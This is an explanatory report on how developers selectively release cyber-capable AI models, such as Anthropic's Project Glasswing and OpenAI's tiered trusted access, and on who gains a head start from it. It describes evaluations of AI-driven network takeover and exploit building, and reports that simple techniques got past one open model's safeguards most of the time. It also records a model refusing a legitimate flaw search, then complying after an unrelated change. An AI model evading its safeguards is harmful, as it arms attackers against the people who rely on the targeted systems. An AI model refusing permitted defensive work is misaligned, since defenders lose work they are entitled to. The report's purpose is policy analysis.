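# Selective release of frontier AI: who gets early practice and what it does to competition

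## What is selective release, and why do developers choose it?

Selective release is the practice of giving a capability to chosen users while withholding it from others who would pay for it. In artificial intelligence, the capability is usually a new model or a less restricted version of one, and the developer chooses the users. The practice drew wide attention in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to a limited group of organisations, most of them large technology companies, instead of putting it on sale. It called this arrangement Project Glasswing.

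Instead of selective release, a developer can choose general release, open-weight release or withholding. Under general release, any customer who accepts the terms can buy access, normally through the developer's own servers, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter them, and nobody can recall them. If the developer withholds the model, no outsider can use it.

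Beta testing is the practice most like selective release, because it also gives a few outsiders the product first. But beta testers help the maker find faults before a planned sale, and people who have to wait lose little. In selective release, the developer wants some people to have the capability while others lack it, and may have no date in mind for ending that exclusion.

Early access is permission to use a capability before it is generally available. A launch partner is an organisation the developer names as a first recipient. Some developers also run a trusted-access programme, a standing scheme that vets applicants and gives approved ones a less restricted model. The head start is the time between a chosen user's first access and the moment outsiders can use an equivalent capability. That equivalent may come from a competitor, so the developer does not control how long the head start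 lasts.

Access is also different from operational practice, meaning experience of using a capability in real work and the routines, tools and judgment that come from it. A developer can grant access in an afternoon, but practice takes longer to build. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the example of a hospital or utility that receives a powerful security model. Its staff must learn to supervise the tool and fit it into systems that cannot stop running, and the tacit knowledge this takes "does not appear overnight". The early users of Mythos Preview began building such knowledge within weeks. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they ran the model at large scale, exchanged best practices and worked with third parties to sort through its findings. When outsiders get an equivalent model, these early users may still be ahead in practice.

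### Software flaws and what happens to them

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its makers didn't intend. A classic example is the buffer overflow, in which a program reserves a fixed amount of memory for an input, such as a user's name, but doesn't check the input's length. Input that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker who crafts it carefully can crash the program or make it run the attacker's own instructions. Finding a vulnerability and turning it into a working attack, called an exploit, are different skills, and a model can be much better at one than the other.

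Someone who finds a flaw in another party's software normally reports it privately, gives the maker time to write a fix (a patch), and then publishes the flaw, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A publicly disclosed flaw usually gets a standard identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses CVE records to compare firms with and without Mythos Preview, because each record includes a date, the affected vendors, measures of severity and usually the finder's name. Mosk acknowledges that CVE counts include only the flaws people decided to publish, so they miss those a company has found but not yet fixed.

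Writers use "zero-day" in two senses. The first is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, who has therefore had zero days to fix it. Leicht uses this sense in the May 2026 essay *Cut Off* when imagining an intelligence agency that keeps a stock of zero-days to itself. Mosk counts only flaws that attackers were already exploiting at the time of disclosure, which is a much smaller set.

A published patch does not protect users until they install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users the patch gap. During this gap, an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack anyone who has not updated. A software maker with a model that finds flaws quickly can fix its own code before attackers look there, but an attacker with the same model can find the flaws first.

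### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that is tiny by present standards. Because the company worried about disinformation and propaganda, it released progressively larger versions of the model over nine months and shared it early with selected research partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, notes that OpenAI called these practices "staged release" and "partnership-based model sharing", and said they were meant to give people time to study the model's properties and its effects on society.

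Early access to GPT-4, in March 2023, was more commercial. On launch day OpenAI presented companies that had already built products on the model, including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley, and Microsoft disclosed that its Bing search chatbot had been running on it for weeks. This was close to beta testing, since general sale followed quickly, but those firms had working products on the day their competitors first saw the model.

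Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026 combined a stated motive of danger, as in 2019, with recipients that were mostly large businesses, as in 2023. The company also said that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. RUSI sees this more as consolidating an existing business model than as breaking with the past. That seems right about the method, but the stakes for those left out had grown. A researcher without the full GPT-2 lost some months of study, while a software company without Mythos Preview had to defend its products with weaker tools than its competitors used.

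### Reasons for restricting access

Developers say they limit release to prevent misuse. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to break into software. According to Mosk, that ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, so Anthropic could not leave it out as a separate component. It could add safeguards, meaning training and filters that make the public version refuse dangerous requests. On 2 June, however, Anthropic wrote that safeguards robust enough for general release did not yet exist at its own company or, to its knowledge, at any other. Safeguards have trouble separating legitimate requests from dangerous ones because a maintainer checking a program and a thief planning to attack it may type the same thing. A week after that statement, Anthropic launched Fable 5, which RUSI describes as a Mythos-class model for general use. Either Anthropic finished the safeguards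 very quickly or it required less of them than its June statement implied.

Regardless of a model's dangers, a developer may limit access because computing power is scarce. Leicht points out that another copy of an office program costs its maker almost nothing, while every additional answer from a large AI model occupies expensive chips. A developer short of chips has to turn some users away. Falling prices do not solve this, because they make last year's capabilities cheap, while the newest capabilities tend to cost more than the previous ones.

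Leicht also stresses distillation, or training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. This requires largely unrestricted access to the better model, and reports link it to the success of developers who trail the leaders by six to nine months. A developer whose model can be copied that soon has little time to earn back the cost of research, so it may vet customers as one defence against distillation.

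Developers also have commercial reasons for selective release. RUSI notes that privileged ties to the US government can help a developer win contracts and keep competitors out, that being a trusted partner is worth money, and that talk of catastrophic risk can raise investors' expectations. Governments add pressure when they want to see a model first or decide which foreigners may use it.

These motives are hard to tell apart in April, when they all favour restricting access, but they predict different behaviour later. A developer worried about misuse should widen access as safeguards improve or defenders finish their repairs, and should choose partners based on what they protect. A developer short of chips should widen access when new data centres open, or raise its prices. A developer afraid of distillation should exclude AI competitors and bulk buyers, even honest ones, but admit a small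 hospital. If the restriction continues after it stops serving safety, for instance because anyone can download an equally dangerous model, commercial motives become the more likely explanation.

### Danger as advertising

Some observers dismissed the restriction of Mythos Preview as a publicity stunt that advertised the model by calling it too powerful to sell. Leicht thought this was refuted when OpenAI also restricted its comparable model, which had been expected to get a broader release. But OpenAI's decision is weak evidence, because a competitor would also copy a successful advertisement. Tests by people with no commercial interest in the model are stronger evidence.

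The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such tests in April. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access, but declined to say whether it could beat good defences.

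In May, a newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used ExploitBench, a test in which a model has to build working exploits for known flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 and Anthropic's best public model at the time scored 38.1, according to Mosk.

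The most careful assessment of whether Mythos Preview was overhyped is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend (with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the dispute arose because sceptics who saw little difference between the two models were often looking at scores from an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one the Glasswing partners received.

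But the index mostly measures how well a model builds exploits. Epoch AI thought it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Partners found a great many, but they had up to $100 million in usage credits to spend on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview gave the maintainers of curl one low-severity flaw and four false positives, though curl is heavily audited and other AI tools had already scanned it. The model's advantage in finding flaws was more that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves scarce human time.

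The two parts of the case for selective release rest on different skills. Mythos Preview is dangerous in the wrong hands because it can build exploits, and the evidence for that ability is strong. The benefit to defenders depends largely on finding flaws, where the model's advantage over those already on sale is less certain. The danger was therefore real, but a true warning can also be good publicity, and no test can show that danger was the only motive for limiting the release.

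### Differential access and the adaptation buffer

The fullest theory of how to restrict access was published in May 2025, about a year before Mythos Preview. In it, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, coined the term "differential access" for shaping access to a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. They objected that developers habitually asked only what harm a capability could do, and never whether the defenders who needed it could safely have it. Refusing everyone, they argued, can leave defenders with nothing comparable to what attackers have, because attackers may steal a model, build their own or use an open-weight one.

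The framework has three approaches, from loosest to tightest:

- **Promote access** suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens them to all, or pushes adoption among important defenders with early access, subsidies and help from service providers.
- **Manage access** is for the middle of the range. The developer checks who its customers are and controls which functions each may use. This costs more to run and slows adoption, so defenders whose work protects many others come first.
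- **Deny by default** is for capabilities that would give an attacker something like the power of a state. Only a few vetted defenders get in, under constant monitoring. At the extreme, only the developer and governments use the model, and others get weaker tools derived from it or have it tested against their systems on their behalf.

Which approach to choose depends on the model's capability, the goal, how much society relies on the defenders, and how securely they can handle the tool. Ee and Kraprayoon see Project Glasswing as a version of their proposed "rapid response force of keystone defenders", which the framework classes as managed access. But Anthropic ran the programme with roughly 50 initial partners and no general sale, which looks closer to deny by default. OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, which gives qualifying defenders graded access to a specialised model,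 fits managed access better.

All of this gives society time to prepare. Researchers call the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Unlike a head start, which only organisations with access get, the buffer helps everyone, including a water company that will never see the model but can still install updates and strengthen its passwords. Ee and Kraprayoon compare the buffer to a pandemic lockdown, which is useful only if someone develops and distributes a vaccine in the meantime. They worry that AI finds flaws faster than people can test and release patches. Patches need testing because a careless one can do great damage itself. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world.

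They acknowledge that a buffer delays the benefits of a new model, makes a developer's claims harder to check because few outsiders can try the product, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends a good deal on how long the buffer lasts.

### How long a head start lasts

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, so in December at the earliest, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards.

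Most outside estimates of how long a head start lasts begin with the lag between the best closed and open-weight models, since an open-weight release ends the head start for good. Based on past trends, Ee and Kraprayoon put this lag at about eight months. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. CAISI (2026) likewise found that model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Public tests can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, though. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 general benchmarks from May 2026, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers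 cannot see in advance.

Open models could trail by fewer months and still be no closer in ability, because the leaders were also speeding up. AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for AI cyber capability from eight months to 4.7, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Dividing the lag by the doubling time gives a gap of 0.75 to 1.25 doublings in 2025 and 0.85 to 1.5 in 2026. This rough arithmetic gives no sign that the gap shrank.

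Events then moved faster than Anthropic had forecast, at least on one reading of the forecast. In July, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was still well behind the leading American models. In a joint test with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

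Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, and withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use. The two-week delay was a brief selective release, even though, according to the Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, Z.ai presented the model as a challenge to the restricted access that Mythos represented.

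*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's analysis of 29 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), says "those models have now arrived." In its simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, the public head start lasted less than five months, from 7 April to the end of August.

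Sources differ on whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), a post on a web-hosting company's blog, gives figures that suggest near parity on one test, with working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts against 56 for Mythos Preview. But *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier was six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's broader index. Counting back from August, that means January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic also has reasons to describe a freely available competitor as dangerous, which is some reason to prefer the broader index.

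Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, about seven months after the April announcement. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on three new and harder simulations the model matched Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic had released in June. According to Mosk, launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so their head start over users of open-weight models was probably between five and eight months.

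The head start over other outsiders was shorter. OpenAI's vetted users had a strong alternative in the spring, and by July four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones", at least when testers switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face.

It is less clear what attackers have done with the new open-weight models. Ament and colleagues showed in October that GLM-5.3, with about $1,000 of computing power, could build attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser by working backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. Yet Blanco, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That is mildly reassuring, though the weights had been out for little more than a month and attackers seldom disclose which tools they use.

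## Who gets access first, and how are they chosen?

A company's own staff are the first to use its new model. Anthropic's launch partners were working with Mythos Preview in March, so Anthropic's own engineers must have had it earlier. Outsiders seldom learn how long the staff had a model before anyone else did.

OpenAI has published unusual detail about how its staff use AI. Its researchers hand work to agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process by which a finished model answers its users.

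OpenAI's researchers also use a lot of AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day and the top tenth at least $7,000. In OpenAI's November figures the median was $2,400, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000. At list prices, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year for one researcher over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, so an outside laboratory would have to pay more than OpenAI does to work the same way.

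Mink, writing in the newsletter The Rundown AI, suggests that early access lets developers work out research routines and large budgets let them use those routines at scale. It is unclear from the spending figures how much of OpenAI's advantage comes from having a model early, because an outsider with the same budget could do a good deal with models already on sale.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners for the programme, including Anthropic itself. Of the other eleven, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft sell cloud computing, while Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA make devices, chips or network equipment. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell competing security products. JPMorganChase was the only bank and the Linux Foundation the only nonprofit. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software,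 without naming them. IBM joined in May.

Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, where a token is the fragment of text a model reads or writes at one step. Few paid this from the start, because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. An even split among the first 50 or so organisations would be about $2 million each, but Anthropic didn't publish the actual split and meant the credits to cover later participants too. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners could reach the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those three companies both received the model and resold it to other partners.

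Anthropic admitted partners for defensive security work. In June it said this work included scanning code, writing patches, checking new software before release, simulating attacks, detecting intrusions, and rewriting old programs in languages that prevent memory errors such as buffer overflows. Some of this is hard to distinguish from ordinary product development. A company that rewrites an old program for safety may also make it faster and easier to maintain, and Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best model for coding of any kind.

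On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after talks with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors largely missing from the first group. Many were vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, because anyone who broke into a partner's account could use the model to attack others.

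### The 100-million-person test

In June, Anthropic said it chose partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Giving places to the makers of widely used software is a sensible way to ration a scarce and dangerous tool. Many organisations run the same few operating systems, network devices and code libraries, so when the maker of one of these fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people without access to Mythos. If Anthropic had given the place to one of the maker's customers instead, the customer would have found flaws in code it usually has no right or ability to repair.

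But the number of people affected is a crude measure of harm. An attack that locks 100 million people out of their shopping accounts for an afternoon would pass the test, while one that shuts down the hospitals of a mid-sized country might not. No EU country has 100 million people, so even a company running the whole German power grid would fail the test unless the damage spread to other countries. Anthropic wrote "most partners", which allows exceptions, and the inclusion of water and power companies suggests that it made some. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it chose the exceptions.

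The test also leaves out how much difference access would make. Apple and Google employ large security teams that find many flaws without help. A software library that runs on just as many devices may have two volunteers maintaining it, who would gain far more from each finding but might not keep up with the reports. An ideal recipient would have wide exposure, weak existing defences and enough staff to make repairs. Few organisations have all three, and the test measures only exposure.

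Choosing vendors by size also favours established companies. If two vendors make similar products and one has 150 million users while the other has 40 million, the larger vendor gets the better tool for securing its product. This may be right for public safety at that moment, because more people depend on the larger product, but it can still disadvantage the smaller vendor.

Outsiders can't check the estimates, because Anthropic published neither a full list of partners nor its method of counting. It also didn't publish an equivalent figure for the April group. Anthropic said it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, so the about 200 it admitted make up at most one in a thousand of them.

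### From invitation to application

According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, Anthropic still had no formal application scheme for Mythos-class models in early June, and organisations had spent two months lobbying it for places. Glasswing partners were the first to receive Mythos 5 when it launched that month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* A place in April therefore also brought early access to the next model.

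Access widened over the summer, though the US government interrupted it. In August, Anthropic began letting customers on its Enterprise plans run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. SecurityWeek reported that Project Glasswing kept growing alongside US government partners, but only for organizations that protect critical infrastructure and met strict security controls.

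The larger change came in October, when Anthropic reorganised its trusted-access programme for security work. Its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers. The Defense Access tier covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a paid plan and a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

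Red Team Access also lets users build exploits and carry out authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Only organisations can apply, and up to 75 people in each may use it. An in-house team must provide evidence such as a security certificate or a bug bounty programme that has, for at least a year, paid outsiders for finding flaws, plus proof of its members' skill. A small testing firm can qualify with a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and a redacted report or client reference. Its staff must pass background checks and work on devices the firm controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

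Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and limits each approved organisation to 25 users. Every applicant, even one that operates critical infrastructure, has to show that it has authority to test such systems and must list the work it can't do with Red Team Access.

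Members of Project Glasswing, however, moved into the Specialized tier without a new review for current models, as Anthropic explained in October. This gives companies chosen under the earlier criterion an advantage over new applicants, who are judged by a different one. A water company admitted in June because of the damage an attack on it could do has a level of access that an identical company applying today would probably not get. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since it had already vetted its partners and didn't want to interrupt their work.

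Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). All three cyber tiers include the model. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, about a third of the April price of Mythos Preview. By December, an individual bug hunter could apply for a better model than the one Apple and Microsoft had received in the spring, although not for help building exploits. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

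Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission for each service. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the firm's staff operate the model and clients see only the finished results, and for some defensive products that don't let customers direct the model. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that customers can prompt freely. These rules determine what a security firm can sell using the model, which may matter more to the firm than using it internally.

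Anthropic's October guidance excludes a broad range of applicants: businesses whose main work isn't defensive, organisations whose identity Anthropic can't confirm, and users in countries where the government might force them to hand over access. Anthropic takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but the guidance offers no appeal to another body. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

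### OpenAI's tiers, and Google

OpenAI instead put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April and restricted only how freely the model would help with security work. Under the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, the model refused vetted defenders less often, and a small number of them could also use GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained that second model mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

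The company illustrated the levels with a publicly known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary model refused to write an exploit. The version for vetted defenders wrote one, along with a vulnerable test server to try it on. When asked to run the exploit against a live website, that version declined and offered safer checks, while GPT-5.5-Cyber set up the attack.

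Companies outside OpenAI's programme therefore had access to the same underlying model as their vetted competitors, but it refused more of their requests. In April, companies outside Project Glasswing had to use an older model for everything, including work unrelated to security. Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's arrangement in June, when it put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards.

OpenAI now runs trusted access under Daybreak, its suite of cybersecurity products, in two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as triage and malware analysis. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and controlled research on vulnerabilities, and only organisations can apply. According to OpenAI, all Red organisations may use the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also relaxes refusals in its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2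 Sol, only for Red users. In November it extended the relaxed version of three slightly older models to Blue users whose organisation also had Red approval. In effect, each model launch creates a new order of access, even among users OpenAI has already vetted.

OpenAI says individuals who want Daybreak Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key (a small device that proves who is signing in). The company also considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security "ecosystem". Like Anthropic's 100-million-person test, that last factor favours organisations that many others rely on, but it has no numerical threshold. OpenAI warns that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

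Approved users also may not pass access on to customers. OpenAI has a separate partner programme for that, in which Check Point, Cisco and Cloudflare have taken part. Cisco was also a Glasswing launch partner, so it had early access from two developers at once.

Applicants whom OpenAI turns down seem to have little recourse. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher said they had passed the identity check but were still refused. A support agent replied that staff couldn't override or explain the result, and that the programme didn't allow retries or appeals. Anthropic had accepted the researcher into its own programme immediately, and OpenAI had accepted a colleague on the same team. Support later reopened the case, and a software fault seems at least as likely as a deliberate refusal. Other applicants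 reported similar problems in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*. A few forum posts can't show how often this happens, but without an explanation, applicants can't tell whether they were refused because of a fault or a judgement about them.

Google's role is mostly to receive and distribute access. It was a Glasswing launch partner, and its cloud business sells access to Mythos models, including to customers approved under Anthropic's programme. There is much less public documentation of how Google chooses early users of its own models for security work.

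### Evaluators and independent researchers

Firms and other defenders ask for access so they can protect systems. Outside evaluators ask for it to check whether a developer's claims about its model are true. Independent researchers want to use or study the model for work that the developer didn't choose, such as research on AI safety or biology. An importance test like Glasswing's suits firms and other defenders but suits the other two groups poorly, since an evaluator with excellent security may not maintain any code that others depend on.

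Evaluators include METR, which measures how much work a model can do unaided, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They need access early enough for their findings to affect the release decision, and they often need a version with few safeguards. A test of the public version may show only that a filter blocked a dangerous request, not what the model could do for someone who got past the filter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore asks developers to give evaluators adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards.

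Some evaluations require more than "black-box" access, which only lets evaluators ask a model questions and read its answers. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish this from "grey-box" access, which reveals some of the model's internal calculations, and "white-box" access, which includes its trained parameters, design and training data. Deeper access increases what a thief could take from the evaluator. The risks they list include theft of the model, stolen passwords, accidental leaks and access that continues after the work has ended.

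Hurel and colleagues, with support from Google, held workshops and consultations with 39 experts from developers, evaluators, governments and universities. They found a stand-off in which developers restrict access because of security fears and evaluators lack the information they need. Their proposed remedies include giving each evaluator only the access a particular test requires and ending it on a fixed date. That would make it harder for developers to use security as a reason to refuse all access. But developers would still choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator who needs access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

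Independent researchers' access depends more on their field. Biologists had to wait longer than security teams. In August, Anthropic was still limiting their biology and chemistry work to its Opus models while it set up a programme with the US government and enrolled the first participants. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cyber work doesn't help a biologist, because it relaxes only the cyber safeguards. Neither Anthropic's two verification programmes nor OpenAI's Daybreak is designed for AI safety research.

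Some researchers argue that outside safety groups should have the same models as the developers' own staff. If AI does a growing share of research, people who use an older model will fall behind those who use the newest, and outside safety work will shrink relative to the work it is supposed to check. The size of the gap depends on how fast models improve. Suppose new models double a team's research speed every *T* months, and outsiders get each model *L* months late. Insiders then work 2^(*L*/*T*) times as fast as outsiders. With a lag of three months and a doubling time of twelve, the ratio is about 1.2, which a good team could make up. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lag makes insiders eight times as fast.

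The calculation is simplified, and OpenAI's success rates show that agents still help much more with some research tasks than with others. But it explains why a delay that mattered little in 2024 could become serious even if its length stayed the same. Equal access would also let outsiders pursue safety questions that a developer has commercial reasons to neglect.

Giving outside safety researchers early access has considerable drawbacks. Each additional user adds a way for a model or its secrets to leak, although a few dozen vetted outsiders would add little to the risk a developer already accepts from its own staff. It is also hard to decide who counts as a safety researcher. Penetration testers have recognised certificates and hospitals have registration numbers, but AI safety has no comparable credential. Someone studying how to make models safer may also learn how to make them more capable.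 Access alone would not put outsiders on equal terms with a developer's own researchers, because heavy use is expensive. A group of 20 that used AI as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher would pay about $12 million a year at list prices.

Evaluators have a stronger case for early access than safety researchers in general, because they can't do their job without it and a small number of them can serve everyone. For safety researchers, a sensible start would be to give access to a few groups that accept the same security rules as staff, and to give them credits as the Glasswing partners received. In June Anthropic named "safety testers" among its priorities for later expansion, alongside infrastructure providers and open-source maintainers, but gave no criteria for choosing them.

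The table compares the main programmes as of early December 2026 and shows Project Glasswing as it was when Anthropic ran it by invitation.

| Programme | Who decides | Main criteria | Number admitted | Recourse after refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Glasswing, April to June | Anthropic, after talks with the US government in June | Importance of the partner's code; security requirements | About 50, then about 150 more | None announced |
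| Anthropic, Defense Access | Anthropic | Confirmed identity; defensive work; account security | No total given | Apply again after seven days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Anthropic | Organisations only; proof of testing work; background checks | No total given; up to 75 users each | Apply again after seven days; lower tier possible |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Anthropic with the US government | Authority to test vital systems; Glasswing members carried over | No total given; up to 25 users each | Apply again after seven days; lower tier possible |
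| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic, which set it up with the US government | Research or development in the life sciences | First participants enrolled by August | None announced |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | OpenAI | Identity, risk, intended use, value to wider security; hardware key for individuals | No total given | Support staff told one individual there were no retries or appeals |
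| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | OpenAI | Organisations only; stronger checks; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | No total given | None announced |

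## What do early users learn that later users lack?

It is hard to determine what an organisation gains from several months in one of these programmes. The best evidence comes from early users who published accounts of their work in 2026: Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the network company Cloudflare, Microsoft, Cisco, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and Tenable. (Mozilla got Mythos Preview directly from Anthropic, outside the formal partner group, according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI*.) All of them already had strong security teams, and most sell security products, so they have a reason to describe their methods as valuable. Organisations that got access but achieved nothing with it have little reason to write about it.

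Most of these accounts focus on a "harness", the software around a model. The harness divides up the work, gives the model code to read and tools to run, and stores and checks the results.

### Knowing what the model does well

Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), other models in the same harness found many of the same flaws, but tended to describe an interesting one and stop. Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack, write the code for it, run it and try again if it failed. Cloudflare also learned the model's quirks. In one case, the model refused to look for flaws in a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment.

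This kind of knowledge is easy to write down, and Cloudflare published it six weeks after Project Glasswing began. But one company's lessons may not hold at another. Cloudflare's engineers connected a conventional code scanner to their harness, and the agents that hunt for flaws never used it in a month of runs. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (Cloudflare, 2026) therefore advises against adding such tools early. Taesoo Kim, who leads a security research lab at Microsoft, takes nearly the opposite view in Microsoft's *From research to reality*. Kim's team uses conventional program analysis wherever it can, because having a model read every line is far slower and more expensive. Both may be right about their own systems, but a later user who reads both accounts still has to test the tools on their own code.

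### Directing the model and connecting it

Cloudflare and Tenable both tried the obvious approach of pointing an ordinary coding agent at a repository and asking it to find vulnerabilities, and both gave it up. Such an agent pursues one idea at a time, and its context window (the amount of text it can hold at once) soon fills up. Cloudflare estimates that one session usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository. Its harness instead runs about fifty agents at once. Each gets a description of the surrounding system and looks for one kind of attack in one small area.

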